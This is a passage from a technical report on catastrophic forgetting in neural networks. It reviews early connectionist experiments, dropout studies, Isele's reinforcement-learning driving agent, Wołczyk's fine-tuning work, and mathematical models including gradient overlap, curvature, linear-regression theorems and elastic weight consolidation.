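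French expected sharper representations to generalise less well, and the 1999 review lists poorer generalisation among the drawbacks of this approach. McClelland and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that a network can apply what it learns about one thing to a similar thing only if their patterns overlap.

They also give an example in which overlap both harmed and helped. A network that already knew facts about a few plants and animals had to learn that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When it trained on the penguin alone, it began to treat other animals as swimmers that cannot fly. Its answers about birds became much worse. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because fish also swim and cannot fly, a small case of positive reverse transfer. Whether overlap helps or harms an old item depends on whether that item needs the same correction as the new one. When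 training mixed the penguin with the earlier facts, the network learned about the penguin more slowly but with hardly any interference.

### Prior training and rehearsal

All these networks started from random weights and had been trained only on the source task. McRae and Hetherington argued in 1993 that this was part of the problem, since people bring a lot of prior knowledge to anything they learn. They first trained a network on a large random sample from a highly regular domain, then gave it new items from the same domain in sequence. French's review reports that catastrophic interference disappeared. The proposed reason is that the network had already learned the domain's regularities from the sample, so new items resembled what it had learned and required little change. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, French's summary of a 1993 workshop, adds that Hetherington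 measured forgetting by savings, or how quickly the network relearned old items, and that prior training also reduced overlap. Fast relearning is a weaker result than an unchanged score, so "disappeared" may be too strong.

The early experiments show that sequential training causes forgetting in small networks whose training data the experimenters fully controlled. They cannot be used to predict how much a large pretrained network will forget, because such a network starts the later task with the kind of broad prior knowledge that McRae and Hetherington found protective. Their result does not guarantee that a large model is safe from forgetting, however, since fine-tuning may use material unlike anything in the earlier training.

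Another approach was to mix some of the old items in with the new ones during training. Several researchers, including Ratcliff, tried this and called it rehearsal. According to French, every way of choosing the old items reduced forgetting. But rehearsal is only possible if the old data has been kept.

In 1995, Anthony Robins introduced a form of rehearsal that doesn't require the original training items. Before training on the new items, the experimenter feeds random inputs to the trained network and records the outputs. Each input-output pair is called a "pseudopattern". The outputs reflect the function the network has already learned, so training on a mix of pseudopatterns and new items pulls the network toward its old behavior while it learns the new task. Robins found that this significantly reduced forgetting, though less than rehearsing real items did.

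French and, independently, Ans and Rousset later built systems in which two networks, one for new learning and one for long-term storage, exchanged pseudopatterns. Both systems forgot gradually, somewhat as people do.

### Dropout and trade-off curves

Research on forgetting had become rare by the time Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) published *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*. They begin with a learner that must forget everything. If training on the target task always ends at the same weights, wherever it starts, the fine-tuned model is identical to a direct copy. Its empirical retention is exactly zero, and anything it still gets right on the source task is due to similarities between the tasks. Goodfellow and colleagues say this is true of every learner with a convex loss. That is slightly too broad, because a convex loss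 can have a flat minimum, where the final weights depend on the starting weights. This happens in the two-weight model described earlier, where training on task B leaves $w_2$ unchanged.

Deep networks have many possible end points, so how much they retain is a matter for experiment. Goodfellow and colleagues built three pairs of tasks:

- **Same task, different input format.** Both tasks were to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. Each task shuffled the pixels in its own fixed way.
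- **Similar tasks.** The network judged whether Amazon product reviews were positive or negative, first for one category of product and then for another.
- **Dissimilar tasks.** One task used Amazon reviews and the other used MNIST images of only two digits. To make the inputs the same size, they compressed the reviews from 5,000 numbers to 784.

They compared ordinary gradient descent with dropout, which randomly switches off units each time the network sees a training example, in this case about half of the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs. They combined each method with four activation functions, which turn units' summed inputs into outputs. For each of the three task pairs, they trained 25 networks per combination, 600 in total, with randomly chosen settings, including layer size.

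Goodfellow and colleagues trained each network on the old task until its error on held-out data had not improved for 100 passes. They then trained it on the new task, recording the error on both tasks after every pass. They plotted each pair of errors as a point, with old-task error on the horizontal axis and new-task error on the vertical axis. The trade-off curve for a method follows the lower-left edge of the points from all 25 networks.

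Suppose one method produces points at 2% old-task error and 40% new-task error, at 3% and 10%, and at 8% and 4%. All three lie on its curve because each reduction in new-task error comes with a higher old-task error. A point at 4% and 12% would be left off the curve because the second point has lower error on both tasks. The left end of a curve shows how well the method can preserve the old task, and the lower end shows how well it can learn the new one. A curve closer to the lower-left corner is better. If two curves cross, the better one depends on which task matters more.

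These curves show the best result each method achieved at any point in training, in any of 25 networks. Training on the new task also stopped according to the combined error on both tasks, unlike in ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison between methods is therefore fair, but the results probably understate how much a typical network forgets.

Dropout did better than ordinary training on all three task pairs, at remembering the old task, at learning the new one and at compromises between them. The choice of activation function had no such consistent effect. The logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, was worst under some conditions and best under others. Another 2013 study, which tested one pair of tasks and one network per method, had recommended "local winner-take-all" as resistant to forgetting. In this method, only the most active unit in each small group passes on its signal. In the larger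 comparison, local winner-take-all with ordinary training came last of the eight combinations on the similar tasks, and it was not the best at remembering on any pair. Maxout, which passes on the highest value in each group, was the only activation function on the overall frontier for all three pairs, and only when combined with dropout.

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that dropout reduced forgetting because it works best with larger networks, which have spare capacity for a second task. The best dropout network for ordinary digit recognition had 56% more weights than the best one without dropout. But on the dissimilar tasks, dropout reduced forgetting even though the best dropout networks were usually smaller than the best ones without it, so size cannot fully explain the effect.

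In the best network trained on the shuffled digits, the first layer's weights hardly seemed to change, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the higher layers had adapted instead. This was surprising because a network could in principle keep its knowledge of pen strokes and relearn only which pixels make up a stroke, by changing the first layer.

*Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism For Continual Learning* (2020) again found slower forgetting with dropout. It suggests another explanation, that dropout leads a network to use different pathways for different tasks, and that these pathways stay consistent while the network trains on later tasks. If so, dropout may work partly by reducing the overlap that French had explicitly tried to remove.

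## Reinforcement learning experiments: a driving network retested on its first task

The networks in the early experiments learned from fixed lists of examples, each with its right answer. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and penalties instead of right answers, and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. Its actions largely determine which situations it encounters, so when its behavior changes, its training data changes. An agent can therefore lose a skill because it no longer reaches the situations where it would use it.

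In 2017, Isele and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and the Honda Research Institute trained a simulated car on one type of intersection, fine-tuned it on another and retested it on the first. A workshop paper by Isele and Cosgun covers the same tests and adds a small trial with recordings from a real car. Isele's 2018 doctoral dissertation, *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning On Mobile Robots*, gives the fullest account.

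### The car and its network

The car starts from a standstill at an intersection, with its path already fixed. The network controls only when the car goes. It has five actions: go, or wait for one, two, four or eight time steps of 0.2 seconds each. After the go action, the car follows its path until it gets across or crashes. A trial ends after 100 steps (20 seconds).

SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, supplies the other cars. They drive at up to 45 miles per hour, and a new one appears in each lane about every five seconds on average. The network receives an unobstructed view from above, as a grid of 18 by 26 cells that records the position, heading and speed of every car.

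The network is a deep Q-network. For each action, it estimates how much reward the car will collect from then on if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The car takes the action with the highest estimate, except that in training it picks one at random 5% of the time to try alternatives. The car gains 1 point for getting across, loses 1 point for a collision, and loses 0.01 points at every time step. A car that waits out all 100 steps therefore loses about as much as one that crashes immediately.

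Since nobody supplies correct estimates, training uses later estimates to correct earlier ones. Each experience consists of a situation $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. The loss for one experience is

$$L = \left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\right)^2$$

where $Q$ is the network's estimate and $\gamma$, a number up to 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, waiting one step costs 0.01, and the best action after that has an estimate of 0.80. Waiting should then be worth 0.79. If the network's estimate for waiting was 0.60, training raises it. Isele and colleagues actually added up the rewards over several steps before using an estimate, because estimates are poor early in training.

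A buffer holds the car's latest 1,000 experiences, and each training iteration draws 60 of them.

### How similar the five tasks are

Three of the five tasks involve single-lane roads: a right turn, a left turn and a straight crossing. The other two are a left turn across two lanes and a crossing of six lanes. Isele and colleagues trained a separate network on each task for 25,000 iterations, then tested it on all five without further training. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, with tests in rows and networks in columns. The last column averages the four networks that had not trained on that row's task.

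| Tested on | Right turn | Left turn | Two-lane left | Straight | Six-lane | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | **99.0** | 98.5 | 81.1 | 98.1 | 74.1 | 88.0 |
| Left turn | 87.7 | **96.3** | 76.8 | 95.1 | 66.2 | 81.5 |
| Two-lane left | 70.1 | 76.3 | **91.7** | 74.5 | 74.6 | 73.9 |
| Straight | 87.2 | 97.2 | 79.0 | **97.6** | 69.9 | 83.3 |
| Six-lane | 58.7 | 60.7 | 72.3 | 62.4 | **78.5** | 63.5 |

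No direct copy beat the network trained on the task itself, but some came within one percentage point. The left-turn network succeeded in 98.5% of right turns, but the right-turn network succeeded in only 87.7% of left turns. A car turning right can ignore one of the lanes that matter in every other task, so a network trained only on right turns may never learn to account for that lane.

Almost all the failures were collisions. On right turns, the six-lane network crashed 25.8% of the time. Its successful turns took 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for the right-turn network, so it probably tended to go too soon.

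### The retest on the source task

For the reverse-transfer test, the network trained on a source task for 10,000 iterations and then on a target task for 25,000. The five tasks give twenty such pairs. Isele and colleagues deliberately stopped the source training when the network had learned a good deal but could still improve, which made any benefit to the target task easier to see.

Success on the source task fell after fine-tuning. Averaged over the four possible target tasks, it was slightly above the score of a direct copy. Isele and colleagues describe this advantage as a trend and conclude that the network retained some information. By this test, the network lost most of what the source training had specifically added, and there was no positive reverse transfer on average.

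The short source training limits how far this result generalizes. A fully trained network might have more skill to lose, or might retain it better, but the experiment did not test either possibility. Isele did train one network on right turns for 200,000 iterations while testing it on the other four tasks. Its scores on those tasks rose at first, then fell as it approached its best performance on right turns. The network had never trained on the four tasks, so this was not forgetting in the usual sense. But it means the baseline for empirical retention depends on how long the direct copy trained.

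The network was also small, with somewhere between 100,000 and 250,000 weights in two convolutional layers (which scan the grid for local patterns) and one layer of 100 units. The retest measured only the success rate, which doesn't distinguish failures where the car crashes from failures where it never moves.

For a real-car trial, Isele and Cosgun took a network trained in simulation and fine-tuned it on about a minute of recorded traffic at a junction in Mountain View, California. When they retested it on a simulated left turn, it consistently ran out of time. They suspected it had overfitted to the small recording. The success rate collapsed because the car had become too cautious, which is different from forgetting how to avoid other cars.

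### Did separate situations protect the old skill?

The network retained the two multi-lane tasks best, and these had the least in common with the other tasks. Isele and colleagues suggest that a network training on a single-lane task rarely encounters the situations that occur on a multi-lane road, so its behavior in those situations may not change. As support, they note that the multi-lane skills survived best when the network was fine-tuned on the right turn, which overlaps least with the multi-lane tasks.

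This explanation is plausible, but the retention measure would tend to produce the same pattern even if the explanation were wrong. When the tasks are similar, there is little advantage over a direct copy to retain. That advantage is only half a point when the source task is the right turn and the target is the left turn. When the target is the right turn, it is 21.6 points for the two-lane left turn and 19.8 for the six-lane crossing, the largest values in their rows.

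If fine-tuning preserved 30% of the gap for every pair of tasks, however similar, empirical retention would be 6.5 points for the two-lane left turn after right turns, 5.9 for the six-lane crossing after right turns, and 0.15 for the right turn after left turns. The least related tasks would appear to retain most, even though the same share had survived everywhere. The gaps for the actual networks were probably smaller because the source training was short, but the order may well be similar. To support the explanation, the surviving share itself would have to be higher for unrelated tasks. A better test would be to record which situations the car encounters while training on the target task and check whether its old decisions last longer in those it never encounters.

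Another difficulty, in theory, is that training on right turns can change the network's estimates for six-lane roads even if the car never encounters one during fine-tuning. Different traffic can still produce overlapping internal representations, which French blamed for forgetting in small networks.

### Five intersections in a row

Isele and colleagues also trained a single network on all five tasks in sequence and tested it on every task at regular intervals. They began with the straight crossing, which at first improved performance on every task, though less on the multi-lane ones. After about 5,000 trials, performance on right turns began to fall while the network was still training on the straight crossing.

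When training moved to the six-lane crossing, performance on the two-lane left turn improved, but the network catastrophically forgot the single-lane tasks. Training on the single-lane left turn helped the other single-lane tasks and harmed the six-lane crossing. Performance on similar tasks thus tended to improve together, but the right turn was an exception. Training on it harmed the multi-lane tasks much more than training on the straight crossing or the left turn did. Isele and colleagues suspect this is because the network can ignore one lane when turning right, and a network that learns to ignore that lane will make mistakes on tasks where it matters.

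This result and the finding that multi-lane skills survived best after right turns can both be true, because they use different baselines. If success on the two-lane left turn fell from 91.7% to 77% after training on right turns, and to 79% after training on ordinary left turns, right turns would have done more damage. But direct copies score 70.1% and 76.3% respectively, so empirical retention would be 6.9 points after right turns and only 2.7 after left turns.

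Isele and colleagues chose an order of tasks that demonstrates forgetting and used it throughout. Their results are good evidence that a network of this kind can forget, but they cannot show how often a randomly chosen order would cause forgetting.

### Keeping old experiences

The small buffer could explain much of this forgetting. Each task produces 10,000 experiences, but the buffer holds only 1,000, so it contains nothing from the old task once the network is a tenth of the way through the new one. In *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, Isele and Cosgun (2018) tested this explanation on the same five intersections by changing which experiences the buffer kept.

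With unlimited storage for past experiences, the network resisted forgetting and did better than single-task networks with the same amount of training. It forgot earlier tasks when it could store only 1,000 experiences. One network could therefore handle all five intersections if it kept training on them, just as McCloskey and Cohen's network could learn all its addition problems when training mixed them. Every run used dropout, which had reduced forgetting in experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, but the network still forgot when storage was limited.

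Unlimited storage is impractical over a long series of tasks, so Isele and Cosgun added a limited long-term memory beside a small buffer of recent experiences. They compared four rules for deciding what the memory should keep:

- **Surprise** keeps the experiences on which the network's estimate was most wrong.
- **Reward** keeps those that led to the largest rewards or penalties.
- **Distribution matching** keeps a random sample of everything so far.
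- **Coverage** keeps experiences that differ from one another, by discarding those with the most close neighbors in memory.

Surprise and reward failed to prevent catastrophic forgetting on the driving tasks. Isele and Cosgun think surprise failed because it selects what the network has not yet learned, which doesn't serve the purpose of preserving existing knowledge. Distribution matching and coverage succeeded, with results close to those with unlimited storage.

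Distribution matching works by giving each experience a random number when it arrives and keeping those with the highest numbers. If the memory has room for $|B|$ experiences, then after $t$ of them each has the same chance of still being there:

$$P(\text{kept}) = \min\left(1, \frac{|B|}{t}\right)$$

The drawback is that a task with little training gets little space. In one test, the network trained on right turns for 2,000 iterations and on the six-lane crossing for 25,000. At one experience per iteration, right turns would fill about 7% of a random sample. Selecting for coverage kept more right-turn experiences, and the network retained more of its skill at right turns while performing about the same on the six-lane crossing.

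The best selection rule also depended on the tasks. When an agent navigated between rooms on a grid, performance on old tasks without selection dropped to zero almost immediately, and distribution matching preserved the most performance. On handwritten digits learned two at a time, surprise worked relatively well and coverage did worse than usual. Distribution matching was the most consistent of the four rules.

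### Skills lost before the agent needs them

In the driving experiments, the source and target tasks were separate. An agent can also forget an old skill that is part of the new task, if it needs the skill only later in that task. Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues examined this in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They divide a task's situations into those close to the start, which the agent meets all the time, and those further away, which it reaches only after mastering the close ones. A pretrained agent may be excellent in the far situations but lose that ability while training on the close ones.

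They describe two ways this happens. In a "state coverage gap", pretraining covered mainly the far part of the task, so the agent has to learn the beginning from scratch. In an "imperfect cloning gap", the agent has learned to imitate an expert at the whole task, but small errors keep it from getting far. In both cases the agent spends early fine-tuning near the start of the task and gets worse at the far part.

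The clearest case was a simulated robotic arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, all in one attempt. The pretrained network could do the last two stages but not the first two. During ordinary fine-tuning, it forgot the last two before it had learned to reach them, then relearned them slowly. Its learning curve was almost identical to that of a network starting from random weights, so pretraining brought no visible benefit.

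After 100,000 training steps, the network's success rate on the final stage had collapsed to zero, although it still gave high probability to some of the correct actions. Small losses in accuracy compound when a task requires many consecutive decisions. If success required 50 correct decisions in a row, an agent that got each one right 99% of the time would succeed in about 61% of attempts, and one that got each right 95% of the time would succeed in about 8%. A network can therefore have a success rate of zero and still retain part of the skill. By 500,000 steps, the probabilities of the correct actions had collapsed too. When the network eventually relearned the stage, it used a different policy (its way of choosing actions).

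An agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* partly recovered a skill it had lost during fine-tuning. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained the agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from the first room and kept testing it in Room 7. Its success there dropped considerably while it was learning the earlier rooms. Its success began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 again, but did not return to its original level.

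Both experiments are evidence that avoiding the situations a skill applies to does not generally protect it during training when the same weights control behavior elsewhere. They don't refute Isele and colleagues' explanation for their own networks, which concerned a small advantage over direct copies and not the preservation of the full skill.

Two of the remedies that Wołczyk and colleagues tried make the cause easier to identify. Both penalize the network for departing from its pretrained policy $\pi^*$, but they apply the penalty in different situations:

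$$L_{\text{BC}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{stored}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\big)\right]$$

$$L_{\text{KS}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{current}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its action probabilities are from the pretrained ones. Behavioral cloning (BC) applies the penalty in stored situations from pretraining, so it is a form of replay. Kickstarting (KS) applies it in the situations the agent currently encounters. If agents lose skills in places they have stopped visiting, BC should protect those skills but KS should not.

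Results from the robotic arm and *Montezuma's Revenge* fit this prediction. With behavioral cloning, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of attempts, and the game agent kept a stable success rate in Room 7. Kickstarting failed completely on both tasks, where it had the further disadvantage of tying the agent in the early stages to pretrained behavior that was useless there.

Results were more mixed in NetHack, a game set in a randomly generated dungeon. The pretrained network had learned from 115 billion recorded moves by AutoAscend, a rule-based program, and scored just over 5,000 points. It rarely left the first level, so fine-tuning began almost entirely there. Ordinary fine-tuning made the agent worse, and it did not recover. Kickstarting raised the score to over 10,000, twice the previous best for a neural network, and behavioral cloning came second. Kickstarting probably worked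 here because the agent had learned to imitate an expert at the whole game, so its behavior on the first level was worth keeping.

Wołczyk and colleagues also placed the agent in deeper parts of the dungeon, starting each of 200 games from the point where AutoAscend had entered the level. Kickstarting and behavioral cloning both helped on level 4. On a level built around Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, kickstarting had difficulty preserving the skill because the agent met no such puzzles early in fine-tuning, whereas behavioral cloning kept training the agent on the solutions.

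The Sokoban loss may have another cause besides interference between tasks. Solving the puzzle unlocks equipment that is crucial later in the game but brings no immediate reward, so an agent that trains for points has a reason to do something else. A low retest score can therefore reflect a change in what the agent has learned to pursue. Penalties for changing the old policy would also preserve its mistakes, and Wołczyk and colleagues warn that these penalties can hinder an agent when the pretrained policy is poor.

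In further tests on the robotic arm, forgetting occurred at every network size tried, though none of the networks had more than a billion weights. The forgetting became worse as the unfamiliar opening part of the task grew.

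## Mathematical models of when later training harms an earlier task

Training the simulated car on one type of intersection improved its driving at some other types and ruined it at others. Both outcomes follow from how a training step on one task changes the loss on another.

### One small training step

A step of fine-tuning on task B changes the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla L_B$. If the step is small, the loss on task A changes by about

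$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

The dot product multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the weight changes that help B also tend to lower the loss on A. If it is negative, they tend to raise it. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) calls the positive case transfer and the negative case interference. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method alters a step when the dot product is negative.

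The two-weight model from the start of this report provides a check on the formula. When training on A stopped early, both weights were 0.5, and the model's output on A was 1 instead of 2. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is (−1, −1) for A and (−1, 0) for B, so the dot product is 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that one step on B will lower A's loss by 0.1, and the actual drop is 0.095, from 0.5 to 0.405. If the right answer for B had been −0.5 instead of 1.5, the dot product would have been −1 and A's loss would have risen by 0.105.

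### After the source task is fully trained

The small error in these predictions arises because the slope changes during the step. For a total weight change $d$, a better approximation is

$$L_A(\theta + d) - L_A(\theta) \approx \nabla L_A \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^\top H d$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how A's loss curves around the current weights. Thorough training on A brings the gradient close to zero, which leaves the curvature term. At a minimum of A's loss, this term cannot be negative, so a small weight change either leaves the loss unchanged or raises it, whatever task B is.

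An under-trained task still has a nonzero loss gradient, so there is more room for positive reverse transfer, in which later training improves performance on it. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) reports an example in a system designed to share computations between tasks. When training moved on before the system had mastered a task, the loss on that task kept falling during training on the next one. An existing continual-learning method showed no such gains in the same experiment, so incomplete training makes positive reverse transfer possible but does not guarantee it.

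The near-zero gradient is also an average over all of A's training data. At the end of pretraining, a language model could still have a clearly nonzero gradient on chemistry questions if the gradient on other text cancels it. Later training could improve the model's chemistry answers while making others worse, which would fit Harmon and colleagues' finding that answers change in both directions.

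### Distance and curvature

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the curvature term as half the squared length of the weight change times the curvature in the direction of that change. The direction can matter far more than the length. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a change of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first and by 0.00005 in the second. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) derives an upper bound on forgetting from the largest curvature, but describes it as probably loose for networks with many weights.

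Sharply curved directions are rare, so a random weight change would mostly miss them. But *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly 10% of the change from fine-tuning lay along the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature. This alignment made forgetting roughly a thousand times worse than it would have been after a random change of the same size. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

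Peng and colleagues trace the alignment to the weights left by training on A. In a deep network, these weights tend to pass signals strongly in only a few directions. They shape both the curvature of A's loss and the gradients for B, so both are concentrated in the same directions. The mathematical argument covers deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear activation functions. In these networks, the effect appears at two layers and grows with depth.

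In the experiments, the curvature term also matched the early rise in old-task loss, while the gradient term accounted for little of it and sometimes predicted an improvement.

Watts and colleagues tested the approximation on language models with 60 million weights, fine-tuned on code. The curvature term usually overestimated the loss on the original text. Its estimate was close when the fine-tuning learning rate was low, but the error grew with higher rates and longer pretraining.

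They also changed the curvature directly, which is stronger evidence that it matters. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a model to keep its loss low even after a small, harmful change to its weights. With this method, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on the original text by 0.1 instead of 0.5, for the same performance on code. In a model with a billion weights, using the method late in pretraining made the drop in benchmark performance after fine-tuning on mathematics problems 31% smaller. The method did not help after fine-tuning on music data.

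A method that accurately predicts the effects of small weight changes may not work for a whole training run. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, used a linear approximation to predict how small weight changes would affect a language model's preference for the right answer to a factual question. In models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the correlation between predictions and results was at least 0.974 at the standard learning rate. Yet five predictions of forgetting based on this approximation failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the approximation.

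Su and Zhang had more success with an upper limit on each fact's chance of being forgotten. The limit held in all 112 test conditions, but it applied only to facts whose sensitivity to weight changes stayed fairly stable during training.

### A linear model in which forgetting has an exact formula

The approximations so far take the weight change as given. In a linear model, one can also calculate the weight change and see how forgetting depends on task similarity.

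Let the output again be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and let the weights (1, −1) give the right answer for every task. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the answer 1. Training on A from zero weights gives (1, 0), because $w_2$ does not affect the output on A.

Task B has the input $(\cos t, \sin t)$, where $t$ is the angle between the two tasks' inputs. The right answer is $\cos t - \sin t$, but the model's output is $\cos t$, which is too high by $\sin t$. Gradient descent moves the weights along B's input until this error is gone:

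$$(1, 0) - \sin t\,(\cos t, \sin t) = (1 - \sin t\cos t,\; -\sin^2 t)$$

The output on A has now dropped from 1 to $1 - \sin t\cos t$, so the squared error on A is

$$\sin^2 t\,\cos^2 t$$

The factor $\sin t$ is the size of the model's mistake on B, and $\cos t$ is the share of the correction that carries over to A. At a small angle there is little to correct, and near 90 degrees the correction hardly affects A. Forgetting is worst at 45 degrees, where the mistake is substantial and much of the correction carries over.

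The next table adds a network trained only on B, starting from zero. The last column shows the surviving share defined earlier, calculated from errors instead of scores.

| Angle | Weights after A, then B | Squared error on A | Error on A after B only | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | no gap |
| 30° | (0.57, −0.25) | 0.19 | 0.47 | 60% |
| 45° | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 1 | 75% |
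| 60° | (0.57, −0.75) | 0.19 | 1.40 | 87% |
| 90° | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Forgetting is the same at 30 and 60 degrees, but much more of the benefit of training on A survives at 60. Even at 45 degrees, where forgetting peaks, three quarters of the benefit survives.

These shares depend on the true weights. If the weights were (1, 1) instead of (1, −1), training on A and then B at 45 degrees would again leave an error of 0.25 on A. But training on B alone would find the weights (1, 1) and solve A perfectly, so empirical retention would be negative.

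### What the theorems assume about similarity

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, prove the general version of this result. They assume that one set of weights solves every task, that more than one set solves each task alone, and that training on each task continues until its error is zero. For tasks with many inputs, they use principal angles, which extend the angle between two inputs to the spaces that two sets of inputs span. Fine-tuning on B is guaranteed to cause no forgetting, whatever the true weights, only if every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. In the worst case, the loss on the earlier task is $\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta$ for the most harmful angle $\theta$, and the average loss over both tasks is half of that because the loss on B is zero.

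Repeating the tasks changes which angle is worst. After $k$ rounds of training that alternate between A and B, the worst-case loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max_\theta\,(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\,(1 - \cos^2\theta)$$

Between one round on each task and ten, the worst angle falls from 45 degrees to about 13, and the upper bound on the loss falls from 0.125 to 0.009. Very similar tasks cause little forgetting at first, but repeating them removes it slowly.

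Evron and colleagues also prove that a long sequence of tasks can cause almost total forgetting. In the two-weight example, a gradual change causes more forgetting than a sudden one. Going straight from 0 to 90 degrees leaves no error on A, but stopping at 45 degrees on the way leaves an error of 0.25. Increasing the angle one degree at a time leaves an error of 0.97, even though each task is nearly identical to the one before.

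In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025), Evron, Levinstein and colleagues prove that shuffling the tasks prevents catastrophic forgetting in a sufficiently long sequence, even if no task is repeated. The proof still assumes that one set of weights can solve every task.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, reach a different conclusion, that forgetting increases as tasks become more alike. They study very wide networks whose internal features stay almost fixed during training, so that the network behaves like a linear model. They measure forgetting as any change in the outputs on A. For two tasks, their upper bound has the form

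$$\text{forgetting} \le \sigma^2 \cos^2\theta\;\lVert r \rVert^2$$

where $\sigma$ reflects how widely A's data spread in their main direction, $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the tasks, and $r$ is a scaled measure of what the network still has to learn about B. The cosine grows as the tasks align. In the two-weight example, however, $r$ is $\sin t$, which shrinks to zero at the same time, and the bound gives exactly the formula above. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to looseness in the bound. With many inputs, it multiplies the largest cosine by everything left to learn, including parts that have nothing to do with A.

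More alignment means more forgetting when the tasks' answers conflict. If B used A's input, (1, 0), but the right answer were −1, learning B would leave a squared error of 4 on A. McCloskey and Cohen's word lists were close to this case, since each syllable reappeared with a new adjective. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a similar claim from 2025, that forgetting is worst when the signals the two tasks depend on point in opposite directions. Forgetting depends on both whether the inputs are alike and whether the answers are compatible, so a single measure of similarity is not enough to predict it.

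*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) keeps the inputs the same across two tasks and varies the answers. A different fixed "teacher" network supplies the answers for each task, and a "student" network learns from one teacher and then the other. The student uses the same hidden layer for both tasks but separate output weights for each. In the simplest case, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, which is enough to learn both tasks.

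Forgetting was worst when the teachers' hidden weights partly overlapped, which matches experiments on image networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can use separate hidden units for unrelated teachers but has trouble separating teachers that are partly alike. When the hidden weights were identical, the error on A rose quickly after the switch and then fell most of the way back.

They then ran simulations that varied the similarity of features separately from the similarity of readouts, which are the ways a network combines features into an answer. Sorting digits into odd and even, and then into low and high, can use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and then red circles needs different features but can use the same readout. The peak temporary loss was smallest with unrelated features and identical readouts, whereas the loss at the end of training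 was smallest when both were identical. Retesting early or late can therefore lead to different conclusions about which pair of tasks causes more forgetting.

Evron's and Lee's groups agree that intermediate similarity causes the most forgetting after a single switch, though they define similarity differently. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact formula for forgetting in linear regression when B is a randomly transformed version of A. In this setting, intermediate similarity is still worst if the model has far more weights than it needs to fit the data, but if it has barely enough, forgetting falls steadily as the tasks become more similar.

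*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) also finds more forgetting when tasks are less similar. Its upper bounds on forgetting never fall as the difference between tasks grows, and in its experiments forgetting rose with the number of classes in the last task that were absent from the first. Four other tasks came between the first and the last, so these experiments do not directly test the two-task results.

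Forgetting also depends on how much a network's internal features change during training. In *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), forgetting jumped from low to high once the features changed by more than a certain amount, and this threshold depended on how similar the tasks were. Making the network wider reduced forgetting when the weights were scaled to keep features nearly fixed in wide networks, but not when they were scaled to let features keep changing. Results for networks with fixed features, such as Doan and colleagues', may therefore understate forgetting in networks that learn new features.

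### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) turns the curvature term into a penalty. While the network trains on B, it minimizes

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)^2$$

where $\theta_{A,i}^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The importance of each weight, $F_i$, comes from the Fisher information. To estimate it, one takes the slope of the log-probability that the network gives to an answer, squares it, and averages over many examples. Near a minimum, this equals the second derivative of the loss, so the penalty approximates $\tfrac{1}{2}d^\top H d$ without requiring second derivatives.

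In the two-weight example, A's loss has curvature only along $w_1$, so $F$ is (1, 0). Training on B at 45 degrees can then change $w_2$ freely, and EWC reaches the true weights (1, −1), which solve both tasks. An equal penalty on both weights would also restrict changes to $w_2$ and leave errors on both tasks.

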